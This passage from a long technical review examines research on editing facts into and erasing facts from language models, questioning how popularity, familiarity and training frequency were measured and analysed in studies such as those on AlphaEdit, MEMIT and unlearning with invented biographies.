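| Share of edits that succeeded | Famous subject | Obscure subject | Known fact | Unknown fact |
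|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit, 8B model | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| AlphaEdit, 3B model | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| MEMIT, 8B model | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| MEMIT, 3B model | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Fine-tuning, 8B model | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning, 3B model | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.48 |

The gap is in the same direction in every row, but Pan and colleagues give no error bars or group sizes. If each group had 1,000 questions, the AlphaEdit gaps on the 8B model would have a 95% margin of error of about 3 points either way, and both the 6-point and the 4-point gap would exceed it. If one group had only 200 questions, the margin would be about 5 points, and the 4-point gap could be noise. Splitting each measure into two groups also hides any pattern within them. For example, a fact that the model gives once in ten attempts may count as known, as would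 one that it always gives.

### What "known" means

In this experiment, Pan and colleagues count a fact as known if the model can produce the "target answer" before the edit. They also use "target answer" for the answer that the edit is supposed to insert. RealTimeQA supplies one correct answer per question, and they don't mention inventing false replacements, so an edit to a known fact probably inserts an answer the model can already give.

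An edit is usually defined as a change to an answer different from the one the model already prefers, and *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) gives the same definition. If "known" has its natural meaning, the model already preferred the new answer for many of the known facts, so those cases wouldn't count as edits. Their lower success rate is then hard to explain, since there was nothing to overwrite. Perhaps the model could give the answer only under some prompts or sampling settings, or perhaps the editing damaged answers it already had.

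In a news quiz, many of the facts counted as unknown could be ones for which the model has an outdated answer. If a question asks for a country's prime minister and the model confidently names the previous one, the fact counts as unknown, even though the edit has to replace an old answer. Pan and colleagues' description of unknown facts as a void to be filled would not fit such cases.

They also write about overwriting existing beliefs, which would make more sense if they had replaced known answers with different ones. The gap of 4 to 7 points would then be evidence that familiar facts are harder to change. Without an example of an edited question, it is hard to tell which experiment they ran, so the familiarity result is weak evidence either way.

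### Whether famous subjects have clearer representations

Pan and colleagues suggest that a model forms clearer representations of famous subjects because it meets them often and in varied contexts during training, and that locate-then-edit methods can pinpoint these representations more easily. They explain the familiarity result by saying that an established representation resists being overwritten. Both explanations can be true, although they seem to conflict. A model could have a very clear representation of France, which would make the edit easier to target, but also such a strong link from France to Paris that the fact would be harder to change.

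The key-value view suggests a way to test this. If a famous subject produces nearly the same key in every sentence, while an obscure subject's key varies more with the surrounding words, then an edit attached to the key should carry over better to rephrased questions for the famous subject. Pan and colleagues didn't compare keys or any other internal states, so it remains a conjecture that famous subjects have clearer representations.

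Their own figures also count against pinpointing as the explanation. Fine-tuning doesn't compute a key for the subject, yet it did better on famous subjects by 5 points on the 8B model and 9 on the 3B model, about the same as MEMIT's 6 and 9. MEMIT and AlphaEdit also normally change the same preset layers for every fact, so locating a fact more precisely would not help them choose where to edit.

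Like Ma and colleagues, Pan and colleagues didn't separate popularity from familiarity, and here that could have hidden part of each effect. Suppose half the subjects are famous, and 65% of the facts about famous subjects are familiar to the model, compared with 35% of those about obscure ones. If the two effects simply add up, fame would help by about 8 points rather than the measured 6, and familiarity would hurt by about 6 points rather than the measured 4.

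### Averages that don't agree

Pan and colleagues also grouped the questions by question word. On the 8B model, AlphaEdit succeeded on 79% of "why" questions and 70% of "which" questions. On the 3B model, the rates were 94% and 83%. They propose that "which" questions involve choosing from a fixed set of rival answers, while "why" questions draw on looser explanatory knowledge that is easier to modify.

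The ranking is less consistent than this suggests. On the 8B model, "why", "who" and "how" questions had identical success rates under each of the three methods. On the 3B model, "where" questions had the highest success rate under MEMIT, at 93%, but tied for the lowest under both AlphaEdit and fine-tuning. News quizzes presumably contain few "why" questions, so the success rate for that group is probably imprecise. If there were 50 of them and 79% succeeded, the margin of error would be about 11 points.

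A more serious problem is that the results are inconsistent with each other. However one divides the questions, the average over all of them must lie between the lowest and highest group averages. For AlphaEdit on the 8B model, the overall success rate would be between 82% and 88% based on the popularity groups, but between 70% and 79% based on the question types. For MEMIT on the 3B model, the three ways of dividing the questions imply three ranges that don't overlap.

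| MEMIT, 3B model | Lowest group | Highest group |
|---|---|---|
| By popularity | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| By familiarity | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| By question word | 0.75 | 0.93 |

The three analyses must therefore have used different questions, tests or editing runs. A comparison within one analysis could still be fair. But results for the same model and method can differ by more than 10 points for no stated reason, so a 6-point gap between famous and obscure subjects is not strong evidence.

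### Side effects and repeated edits

To measure wider damage, Pan and colleagues averaged the edited models' scores on reasoning benchmarks, including ARC and OpenBookQA, two sets of multiple-choice science questions.

| Reasoning score after editing, 8B model | Famous | Obscure | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| MEMIT | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
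| Fine-tuning | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.37 |

Guessing among four options would score 0.25, so the fine-tuned models had little reasoning ability left. On the 3B model, the gaps between groups were 1 to 3 points for MEMIT and fine-tuning, and there was again no gap for AlphaEdit. There are no published scores for the unedited models, so the size of the loss is unclear.

These scores suggest that obscure facts may have seemed harder to edit, and more damaging, simply because there were more of them. A single MEMIT edit would hardly lower reasoning scores this much, so each model had probably received many edits before the test. To score famous subjects separately, Pan and colleagues would have had to edit one copy of the model with only those facts and another with only the obscure ones. If there were more obscure facts, the second copy would have received more edits, and MEMIT is known to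 lose earlier edits as later ones accumulate. This is a less likely explanation for AlphaEdit's 6-point gap, because AlphaEdit withstands long sequences of edits better.

Applying AlphaEdit five times instead of once removed most of that gap. On the 8B model, success rose from 82% to 87% on obscure subjects and stayed at 88% on famous ones. On the 3B model, it rose from 76% to 81% on obscure subjects and from 82% to 83% on famous ones. Success on known facts rose by 2 points on the 8B model and 4 on the 3B model, and success on "which" questions rose by 5 points on the 8B model and 10 on the 3B model.

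AlphaEdit's formula shows why repetition can help. For a single edit in one layer, with no earlier edits to protect, the method supplies only the fraction

$$\frac{s}{1+s}, \qquad s = k_*^{\top}Pk_*,$$

of the change it is aiming for. Here $s$ is the squared length of the part of the subject's key that lies in the directions AlphaEdit is free to use. If $s = 1$, one pass makes half the wanted change, and the next pass works on what is left. Obscure subjects might have keys with a smaller $s$, though nobody has checked. In any case, the results with five passes suggest that many edits to obscure subjects failed because one pass was too weak, and not because those facts couldn't be changed.

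Pan and colleagues recommend five passes only for difficult facts, which would have cut computing time from 83.3 to 56.7 hours in their setup. They don't report reasoning scores after five passes, so the side effects are unknown.

### Two opposite findings on popularity

The two experiments differ in almost every respect except the use of page views.

| | Ma and colleagues | Pan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
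| New answer | A false replacement | Apparently the true answer |
| Facts | CounterFact | News quiz questions |
| Test | Direct and rephrased prompts, scored separately | One success rate, not identified as either |
| Methods | ROME, MEMIT | Fine-tuning, MEMIT, AlphaEdit |
| Models | Llama 2 | Llama 3.1 and 3.2 |
| Edits per model | One at a time | Probably many |
| Popularity groups | Several levels, three measures | Two levels, page views only |

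The choice of method can't be the whole explanation, because both teams used MEMIT and still got opposite results.

The type of prompt can't be the whole explanation either. Pan and colleagues had both original and rephrased questions but published a single success rate. If that rate came from the original questions, it could explain why they missed the drop that Ma and colleagues saw on rephrased prompts. But it couldn't explain why edits to famous subjects succeeded more often, since success on direct prompts also fell slightly with popularity in the earlier experiment.

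How subjects are grouped might matter more. If edits worked best on moderately popular subjects and worst on the most popular, splitting subjects into two groups could show edits working better on the famous half, while a finer split would show a drop at the top. However, Ma and colleagues describe a broadly downward trend, not a rise followed by a fall. For news, page views may also be a poor guide to how often a person appears in the training data, since someone who became famous after training ended would have many page views but hardly appear in it.

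The difference between true and false answers looks like the best candidate explanation. When an edit inserts a true answer, the model may already be inclined to give it, especially if the subject is famous. It would rarely give a false replacement without the edit. Before editing, Llama 2 gave the false CounterFact answer on only 1.1% of direct prompts, so nearly all the success that Ma and colleagues measured came from the edits.

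#### A test with true medical facts

A third experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Can We Edit LLMs for Long-Tail Biomedical Knowledge?*, Yi, Lever and colleagues (2025) used ROME, MEMIT and other methods to insert true medical facts, such as the treatment for a disease. They sorted the facts by co-occurrence, meaning how many documents in PubMed, a medical research database, mention both the subject and the object.

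| Documents mentioning both | Facts in the test set | ROME, direct | ROME, rephrased | MEMIT, direct | MEMIT, rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | 22,952 | 98.0% | 68.4% | 86.2% | 47.4% |
| 10–99 | 4,110 | 98.1% | 70.1% | 89.2% | 48.2% |
| 100–999 | 1,103 | 98.6% | 72.5% | 89.0% | 51.5% |
| 1,000 or more | 210 | 98.7% | 72.5% | 89.9% | 50.0% |

On rephrased prompts, both methods did about 4 points better on facts with 100–999 documents than on the rarest ones, and the groups are large enough that this is unlikely to be chance. Ma and colleagues found a drop for popular facts with the same two methods and the same type of prompt, so the difference between true and false answers is a plausible cause of the opposite results. But the models, subjects and measures of popularity also differed, so the comparison can't confirm that cause.

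Part of the advantage for common facts existed before any editing. BioMedLM, a model trained mainly on PubMed, was 23% less accurate in relative terms on the rarest facts than on the most common, and editing with ROME narrowed this gap to 16%. Fine-tuning also suggests that some of the measured success came from before the edits, because the fine-tuned model scored higher on rephrased prompts than on the prompts used for the edits (40% and 33% for the rarest facts).

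Yi and colleagues attribute part of the remaining gap to facts that have several correct objects, which are more common among rare facts. For example, Evans syndrome, a rare blood disorder, has at least three treatments: corticosteroids, rituximab and removal of the spleen. An edit that inserts one of them competes with the others, and a test that accepts only the inserted treatment counts any other correct answer as a failure.

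Neither the medical study nor the news-quiz study shows that popular facts are easier to replace. If a model's accuracy goes from 60% to 90% on famous subjects and from 20% to 80% on obscure ones, the famous subjects have the higher final score, but the edits raised accuracy more on the obscure ones. None of the three teams ran a direct test. Such a test would take facts that a model gets wrong, insert the correct answer into one copy of the model and a different wrong answer into another, and compare famous and obscure subjects in each copy.

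### How likely the new answer was before the edit

One way to reconcile the findings is to consider the new answer as well as the old one. The better a model has learned the facts about a subject, the more probability it should assign to the true answer and the less to false ones.

| Invented example | Probability of the true answer | Probability of the false replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Famous subject | 0.60 | 0.002 |
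| Obscure subject | 0.10 | 0.020 |

Before an edit, the model gives the true answer a higher probability for the famous subject than for the obscure one, and the false answer a lower probability. If a new answer's starting probability affects how well the edit works, popularity could help in an experiment that inserts one kind of answer and hurt in an experiment that inserts the other.

Ge, Rudzicz and Zhu (2024), in *How Well Can Knowledge Edit Methods Edit Perplexing Knowledge?*, compared the probability of the new object before and after editing. They made 2,000 CounterFact edits to each of three models, using ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning and LoRA, a cheaper form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices. For each edit they calculated

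$$x = -\log p_{\text{before}}(o^*\mid s,r), \qquad y = -\log p_{\text{after}}(o^*\mid s,r),$$

where higher values mean a less likely answer. The two were positively correlated in all 12 combinations of model and method, so answers that were unlikely before an edit tended to remain less likely after it.

| Correlation between $x$ and $y$ on CounterFact | Fine-tuning | LoRA | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
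| GPT-2 Large | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| GPT-J | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

The size of the effect varies widely. A correlation of 0.64 accounts for about 41% of the variance, while the correlations for ROME and MEMIT on GPT-J, 0.06 and 0.08, account for less than 1%. All 12 correlations are statistically significant, but with 2,000 edits even a tiny correlation can be significant.

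A positive correlation also doesn't show that unlikely answers are harder to edit in. Suppose an edit makes every new answer ten times more probable, raising one from 0.05 to 0.50 and another from 0.005 to 0.05. The second is still less likely after the edit, and the correlation would be perfect, even though both answers got the same boost. If the relation is roughly $y = a + bx$, unlikely answers get a smaller boost only when $b$ is greater than 1. Ge and colleagues report the correlation but not the slope, so their result shows how likely new answers are after the edit, but not how hard it was to make them more likely.

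Ge and colleagues also checked whether the original fact's probability predicted the outcome of the edit, and found no significant link. This suggests that strongly held facts don't resist change. But the paper mentions this only as an early result, without figures, and the measure covers only the direct prompt, where Ma and colleagues also found little effect of popularity. Strongly held facts might still resist change on rephrased prompts, or the old answer might return later.

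#### Specific and general concepts

For a second test, Ge and colleagues built 99 chains of concepts, such as British Shorthair, cat and animal. From each chain they took a specific edit, such as making the British Shorthair a kind of dog, and a general one, such as making the cat a kind of plant. All three models assigned lower probabilities to the general false statements on average.

The general edits were less effective with MEMIT on both GPT-2 models and with ROME on GPT-2 XL. Ge and colleagues suggest this is because a general change has more consequences. For example, if cats are plants, then British Shorthairs should be plants too.

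However, only these three of the 12 combinations supported the pattern, and several others showed the opposite. The published tests appear to be one-sided, checking only for specific edits working better, so a p-value close to 1 means that they worked worse. Five of the 12 p-values are above 0.95, including those for fine-tuning and LoRA on both GPT-2 models. In those five cases, general edits would have been significantly more effective under a test in the other direction. How general a concept is therefore doesn't consistently predict how easily it can be edited across methods.

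The likelihood of the new answer is still a reasonable explanation for the conflicting findings on popularity, but the evidence for it is thin. The evidence is weakest for GPT-J, the largest of the three models, when it is edited with ROME and MEMIT, the methods Ma and colleagues used to compare popular and obscure facts. The same comparison is missing for rephrased prompts, where popularity had its effect.

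### Broad and specific questions about the same fact

*KnowledgeSmith* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also compared levels of generality, in 13 models with 1 billion to 123 billion weights. It reports that broad knowledge is harder to update than specific knowledge, because a broad change has to spread consistently to all the more specific knowledge below it. Its published scores support this for one editing method but not for another.

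They covered biology, economics, history and physics, and based each subject's questions on a single fact, such as the discovery of the DNA double helix in 1953. They edited the models with up to 10,000 examples and tested them with four-option questions. A broad question might ask what the double helix is, an intermediate one how it changed molecular biology, and a specific one how it influenced forensic science. The levels therefore mostly distinguish questions about the same fact, rather than different kinds of fact. The levels are also applied inconsistently, since the date of the discovery appears as a specific question in one example and a broad one in another.

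| Average of the published scores | Broad | Intermediate | Specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEND, all training sizes | 28% | 26% | 35% |
| AlphaEdit, 13 models, 1,000 examples | 27% | 28% | 25% |

With MEND, specific questions did best in 19 of 20 comparisons. With AlphaEdit, specific questions did slightly worse than the others, and all three averages are close to the 25% expected from guessing. Luo and colleagues write that specific edits can reach near-perfect accuracy with few examples. The highest AlphaEdit score on specific questions was 83%, for Mistral Small on economics after one example, and it fell to 4% after ten. Each score seems to be based on 24 questions, so the margin of error is up to 20 points either way.

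Some of the AlphaEdit scores also come from models that editing had broken. After 1,000 examples, Gemma 2B's four subject scores were identical on broad and specific questions, and it scored about 23% on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam with four options per question. A model that chose the same letter every time could produce these results. Llama 3.3 70B is a better test because it kept its MMLU score of about 81%. It averaged 39% on broad questions, 41% on intermediate ones and 33% on specific ones, which is the reverse of the reported pattern.

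Luo and colleagues also conclude that history resists editing more than other subjects. With MEND, every history score was between 6% and 15%, well below chance, which suggests that the models kept choosing the original answer, as one would expect if a strongly held fact resisted the edit. But the history questions were built around one fact, the signing of the Declaration of Independence in 1776, so we can't tell from them whether history is unusually resistant or only that date is.

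## How often a fact appeared in training and how hard it is to change or remove

Page views, Wikidata links and PubMed documents are indirect measures of how often a fact appeared in training. Two studies use a much better measure, counting appearances in the training text itself. One team tried to change a model's answers through the prompt, and the other tried to erase facts from its weights. Both found that more frequent facts were harder to change or erase. Neither team repeated the weight edits that gave opposite results for popular subjects, so these studies can't settle that disagreement.

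### Where the page-view measure came from

The use of page views comes largely from PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions that Mallen and colleagues (2022) introduced in *When Not to Trust Language Models*. They took facts covering 16 relations from Wikidata and recorded the monthly views of each subject's Wikipedia article. They chose page views partly because counting entities in a training corpus would have meant matching names to entities across billions of tokens, and the developers of models such as GPT-3 had not released the text. They also needed a measure that didn't involve the answer, because they wanted to predict from the question alone whether a model would know it. A system could then look up only the facts it was likely to get wrong.

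Page views predicted recall only moderately. Within a relation, the correlation between the logarithm of page views and a correct answer was roughly 0.1 for GPT-Neo 1.3B and 0.4 for the best GPT-3 model. For some relations, there was almost no correlation. Models did well on questions about a subject's country even when the subject was obscure, probably because a name often reveals the country. A correct answer to such a question is poor evidence that the model stored the fact.

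Mallen and colleagues also found that larger models improved on smaller ones mainly in questions about popular subjects. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, a model with six billion weights got 15% right and GPT-3 only 19%. They expected that models of any practical size would still fail to recall rare facts. That now looks too pessimistic, given how many rare facts Gemini 3 Pro recalled in WikiProfile.

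### Counting every mention of an entity

In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained 12 models on English Wikipedia and recorded which entities were mentioned in each chunk of text. The corpus has 3.6 billion tokens in 10.5 million chunks. The models have between 170 million and 1 billion weights and were trained on one, two, four or six passes through the corpus.

Searching for an entity's name can miss mentions of it and return text about something else. In an article about the quarterback Josh Allen, "Buffalo" can mean the city or his team, the Buffalo Bills, and "the team" can also mean the Bills. To find such mentions, Gottesman and colleagues combined Wikipedia's own links with two programs, one that matches names to entities and one that works out what phrases like "the team" refer to. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged samples of the text chunks this method found for 1,000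 entities, and rated at least 97% correct, however many chunks the method returned. Precision fell to 84% for a search on the exact name, and to 27% for a search that ignored capitalization and included aliases.

They used these records to compare five predictors of whether the 1B model answered a PopQA question correctly: the number of chunks that mention the subject, the answer, or both, and the page views of the subject and of the answer. The number of chunks that mention both predicted recall best. The model answered 66% of questions correctly when the subject and answer often appeared together, but only 7.4% of all PopQA questions, most of which concern rare facts.

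Co-occurrence had an advantage here because it came from the text the models were trained on. But it was also the best predictor for OLMo-2-1B, Pythia-1.4B and SmolLM2-1.7B, whose training data went far beyond Wikipedia. Lucky guesses might also help it, because a model that doesn't know the answer tends to guess a common one, and common answers appear alongside many subjects. Guessing is probably not the main reason, though, because the count for the answer alone predicted recall less well.

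A co-occurrence count can still include chunks that don't state the fact, such as one that mentions France and Paris in a sentence about a football match. The wording may also matter. Among facts that appeared more than 1,000 times, the 1B model was more often right about those whose subject and answer the text tended to name outright rather than refer to with phrases such as "the 47th president" or "he". Gottesman and colleagues did not vary the wording while keeping the facts the same, so something else may explain the difference.

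### Frequent facts are learned and forgotten more often

Gottesman and colleagues tested the 1B model on PopQA every 20,000 training steps to see when it acquired facts. They classed a fact as learned if the model's answer changed from wrong to right between consecutive tests, and as forgotten if it changed from right to wrong. They also counted how many chunks of training text in that interval mentioned both the subject and the answer.

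Both learning and forgetting increased with frequency. Across all intervals, the model forgot 5.2% of the facts with more than 1,000 mentions. It also learned 8% of the facts with 10 mentions or fewer, so a model can learn uncommon facts too.

A model can only forget facts it has learned, and it has learned far more of the frequent ones, so this doesn't show that it holds frequent facts less securely. Suppose a model knows 600 of 1,000 frequent facts and 50 of 1,000 rare ones, then forgets 5% of what it knows in each group. It has forgotten 3% of all the frequent facts and 0.25% of all the rare ones, even though it held both equally securely. The published percentages appear to be calculated this way, as shares of all the facts in a frequency group. To compare how securely a model holds frequent and rare facts, one would have to divide the number it forgot in each group by the number it knew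 at the start of the interval.

"Forgotten" also overstates some of these changes. If the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.34 and the most likely wrong answer 0.33, a tiny change in the weights can reverse their order. The fact then counts as forgotten, even though the model is almost as likely to give the right answer as before.

### Edits made in the prompt

Gottesman and colleagues then tested whether the 1B model would accept a false answer stated in the prompt. For France's capital, the prompt would be "The capital of France is Rome. The capital of France is", and the edit succeeds if the model continues with "Rome". They used only facts that the model had recalled at one or more tested checkpoints. For each fact, they picked up to 50 false answers of the right type that appeared with the subject in the training text, as Rome does with France.

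They sorted the edits by how often the subject appeared with its original answer (France with Paris) and how often it appeared with the false one (France with Rome). A pair counted as rare if it appeared in 1–10 training steps and common if it appeared in at least 100.

| | False answer rarely appears with the subject | False answer often appears with the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Original answer rarely appears with the subject | Easiest to change | Second easiest |
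| Original answer often appears with the subject | Second hardest | Hardest to change |

How often the subject appeared with the original answer mattered more. This is fairly good evidence that a strong association resists an edit made in the prompt. The subject's fame is unlikely to explain the result. Every subject in the right-hand column appears with the false answer in at least 100 training steps, so all of them must be reasonably common, but edits in that column still succeeded less often when the original pairing was common too.

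More surprisingly, edits worked less well when the false answer often appeared with the subject. The opposite would be expected if edits were easier when the model already leaned towards the new answer. Subject fame could explain some of this, because a subject that often appears with both candidate answers is probably better known than one that often appears with only one, and the four groups don't control for how often the subject appears overall.

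#### What the early checkpoints show

After 10,000 training steps, between 58% and 78% of edits succeeded, depending on the group. By about the end of the first pass through the corpus, strongly associated facts had become much harder to edit. For weakly associated facts, the success rate fell after the first pass, partly recovered in the middle of training and fell again towards the end.

The early figure comes from ten thousand steps, less than 2% of the way through training, when the model had probably learned few of these facts. The test at that stage mostly measures whether the model can copy a word from the previous sentence, which it failed to do in 22–42% of cases even with little stored knowledge to interfere. The figure therefore doesn't show that models hold facts weakly early in training. The ability to copy presumably changes during training too, so the later rises and falls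 could reflect changes in copying as well as in how strongly the model holds the facts.

Copying is also the main reason these results may not apply to edits of the weights. The prompt contains the question's exact wording followed by the false answer, so the model can succeed by repeating that answer. A model might keep giving a fact that appeared thousands of times in training despite a contrary sentence in the prompt, and that fact might still be easy to overwrite in the weights. Larger models may not show the effect even when the edit is made in the prompt, since nearly all of Ma and colleagues' in-context edits to Llama 2, a model seven times the size, succeeded on the direct prompt.

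#### Answers that flipped during training

A fact's history during training is another measure of how firmly the model holds it. Gottesman and colleagues counted how often the model's answer flipped between right and wrong across six checkpoints, 100,000 steps apart, leaving out the first third of training. They also tried to change the final model's answers by putting a false statement about each fact in the prompt. These attempts succeeded more often for facts whose answers had flipped more, with a logistic regression coefficient of 0.54.

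This effect could be strong or slight, depending on how the regression measured flips, which the paper doesn't specify. If it used the number of flips, each flip multiplies the odds of success by $e^{0.54} \approx 1.7$, which would raise a 50% success rate to 63%. If it used flips as a share of the five possible across six checkpoints, each flip multiplies the odds by only $e^{0.54/5} \approx 1.1$, which would raise a 50% success rate to 53%.

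The paper also says that the regression confirms a steadily rising relationship. A logistic regression on a single variable can only fit a curve that rises or falls throughout, so it would have produced one even if the true relationship went up and then down. What it does show is the overall direction, and with a p-value below one in a million, chance is an unlikely explanation. (That p-value would be too optimistic if the regression treated dozens of false answers to the same question as independent edits.)

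The comparison leaves out every fact that never flipped, including those the model got right at all six checkpoints, which are arguably the facts it holds most firmly. The result therefore shows only that very unstable facts are easier to change than slightly unstable ones. The number of flips may also be related to whether the final model could recall the fact at all. If the final model gave a wrong answer, the edit didn't have to overcome the correct one. Comparing only facts that the final model recalled would remove this problem.

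### Erasing invented people from a model

Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, came closer to isolating the effect of frequency, because they controlled how often each fact appeared. They invented 10,000 people, each with a birthday, birth city, university, degree subject, employer and place of work. They turned each person's details into a six-sentence biography and six questions, such as which company the person worked for. Then they trained four models from scratch on this material, using the GPT-2 design with 20 million to 210 million weights.

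A sixth of the people formed the high-count group. Their biographies appeared ten times as often as everyone else's, reworded each time. Another sixth formed the low-count group. The models trained on everyone's biographies but on questions about only half of the people, none of them in either group. A model therefore had to answer questions about these two groups by recalling the biographies.

Measured by accuracy, both groups looked equally well known by the end of training. The models completed biographies with about 99% accuracy and answered questions about either group with about 80% accuracy.

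Krishnan and colleagues then tried to make the models forget one attribute at a time, for one group at a time, by training on

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}}.$$

The second term, weighted by $\alpha$, is ordinary training on questions about other people, included to limit the damage. They compared three choices for the first term. Gradient ascent reverses normal training to lower the probability of the correct answer. SimNPO also lowers that probability, but pushes less hard as the answer becomes less likely. Refusal training teaches the model to reply "I don't know".

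Krishnan and colleagues used only the questions for unlearning, so they could use the biographies to test what the models still remembered. When they used gradient ascent to remove employers from the smallest model, its score on the questions fell below 20% for both groups. But its score on completing the biographies stayed about 20 percentage points higher for the high-count group than for the low-count group. (The score, ROUGE-L, measures the overlap in words between the model's answer and the correct one, so a partly correct answer gets partial credit.) More of the high-count group's biographies also remained after unlearning with SimNPO and in the larger models.

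This is the strongest evidence so far that frequency itself makes a fact harder to remove. Because the details were random, the two groups contained the same kinds of facts about equally unknown people and differed only in repetition. The result also shows why accuracy is a poor measure of strength once a model knows a fact well. Repeating facts ten times as often made no visible difference to recall, but it clearly affected how much survived unlearning. That effect appeared only in a format the unlearning had not targeted, much as page views mattered in Ma and colleagues' experiment mainly when the question was reworded.

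With refusal training, however, biography completion never fell below 98% for either group, so frequency had no visible effect. The models had apparently learned a stock reply to questions without losing the facts. To a lesser extent, this also happened with the other methods in larger models, which stopped answering the questions but could still complete more of the biographies than small models could.

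Unlearning also lowered scores for people it was not meant to affect. In the employer experiment, the score on questions about an uninvolved group fell by 25%, but the score on completing the same people's biographies fell by only 10%. Some of the apparent forgetting was therefore a general loss of skill at answering questions.

### Erasing real facts with counted training text

Krishnan and colleagues tested real facts using OLMo-7B, whose training data is public. They counted how often each fact's subject and answer appeared within 200 tokens of each other, then tried to remove either the common facts or the rare ones.

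| Type of question | Median count, rare facts | Median count, common facts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals of countries and territories | 4,897 | 1,749,344 | 357 |
| Authors of books | 124 | 21,362 | 172 |
| Mixed questions from zsRE | 226 | 185,913 | 823 |

These counts come from a text search, which has the weaknesses that Gottesman and colleagues found in such searches, but those errors are unlikely to reverse gaps this wide. "Rare" is relative here. The rare group includes Aruba and its capital, Oranjestad, which appear together about 44,000 times, compared with 28 million times for China and Beijing.

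Krishnan and colleagues conclude that common facts were harder to remove in all of these experiments. For capitals and the zsRE questions, they report that rare facts faded faster under all three methods and on both tests. The results for books are less consistent, possibly because books had the smallest gap in frequency between common and rare facts. Rare facts about books faded faster on one test with gradient ascent and on the other with refusal training, and they report no difference with SimNPO.

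These groups, unlike the invented people, differ in more than frequency. The common zsRE facts include which continent Canada is in and what brewing produces, while the rare ones include the publisher of *Pac-Man Pinball Advance*. A model that had lost the fact about Canada could still guess North America or work it out from other facts, but it would be unlikely to guess the publisher. The results on real facts make it more plausible that the effect extends to ordinary models, but the results on invented biographies are better evidence that frequency causes it.

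#### Why the tests disagree about what was lost

One test scored OLMo's written answer to a reworded question. The other gave OLMo the question with the correct answer and compared the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next word. For common facts, the written answers sometimes got much worse while the True/False score stayed at 99% or more of its original level.

Both results could be right, because recognising an answer is easier than producing it, and unlearning never trained the model to reply "False". Hypothetically, unlearning might lower the probability of "Paris" from 0.90 to 0.02 and that of "Lyon" from 0.01 to 0.0002, with most of the remaining probability going to irrelevant words. The model's written answer would then almost always be wrong, but "Paris" would still be 100 times as likely as "Lyon", so the model would still choose correctly between the two.

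The True/False test could overstate what a model knows, though. Krishnan and colleagues tested only correct pairs, so a model that always favoured "True" would get a perfect score without knowing any of the facts. Including wrong pairs, such as France and Lyon, would have revealed this. One of the ten worked examples in the prompt also wrongly marks "No" as a false answer to the question of whether sharks are mammals.

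The same split appeared in the tests of wider damage. OLMo got worse at answering unrelated questions in its own words, but its scores did not fall on short versions of two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU and HellaSwag. Multiple-choice tests can therefore understate the damage that people would notice when asking the model questions. They can also show that a model still holds a fact it has stopped giving in its own answers.

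### Facts from fine-tuning and facts from pretraining

Many tests of unlearning use invented facts because these can't have appeared in a model's earlier training data. Researchers add the facts to a finished model by fine-tuning, then try to remove them. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) suspected that this makes unlearning look easier than it is for facts learned in pretraining, the long first stage of training. They tested two models that accept both images and text, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B.

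They compared real people and landmarks with invented ones that they had added to the model by fine-tuning. Under NPO, a method closely related to SimNPO, accuracy on the invented subjects collapsed within the first pass through the unlearning data, while accuracy on the real ones declined much more slowly. The gap was in the same direction but smaller when they averaged over eight methods, partly because some removed almost nothing and others badly damaged the model.

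Their scores in this comparison come only from questions with an image, such as a photo of a landmark and "When was this completed?" A model can fail these questions because it no longer recognises the picture, even though it still has the fact. RMU, one of the other methods, had this effect on real subjects in Qwen3-VL. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from 89% to 2% when the subject was shown in an image, but only from 86% to 84% when it was named in text. This is less of a worry for NPO, which also lowered accuracy on text questions considerably.

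#### A proof that assumes most of its conclusion

Chew and colleagues also argue mathematically that pretrained facts are harder than fine-tuned facts to remove without losing other knowledge. They note that fine-tuned facts can be removed by restoring the weights from before fine-tuning, which preserves everything the model knew then. But this removes all the fine-tuned facts, so it doesn't help if some of them should stay.

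For pretrained facts, suppose the score on the target has to fall by $\gamma$, and moving the weights by one unit can change that score by at most $K$. The weights must then move a distance $d$ of at least $\gamma/K$. Chew and colleagues assume that a move of this kind lowers the score on other knowledge by at least $\frac{\mu}{2}d^2 - \varepsilon_0 d$. Here $\mu$ sets how quickly the damage grows with distance, and $\varepsilon_0$ allows for a small improvement at first. Substituting the shortest possible move gives

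$$\text{cost} \ge \frac{\mu\gamma^2}{2K^2} - \frac{\varepsilon_0\gamma}{K},$$

which is above zero as long as $\varepsilon_0 < \mu\gamma/2K$.

The algebra is correct, but the result depends almost entirely on the assumption that moving the weights in any direction damages other knowledge. This rules out a direction that removes the target fact and leaves the rest alone, but whether such a direction exists is the open question. AlphaEdit depends on such directions existing, at least approximately. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is strong and that their bound holds only under it.

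#### What invented facts can be used to test

An earlier experiment found a much larger difference in the same direction. In *PULSE*, Kawakami, Egashira and colleagues (2025) made a 13-billion-weight version of LLaVA forget either 50 invented people it had learned by fine-tuning or 20 celebrities it already knew. Removing the invented people lowered the model's score on a general test of image understanding by at most about 10%, while removing the celebrities lowered it by more than 90%.

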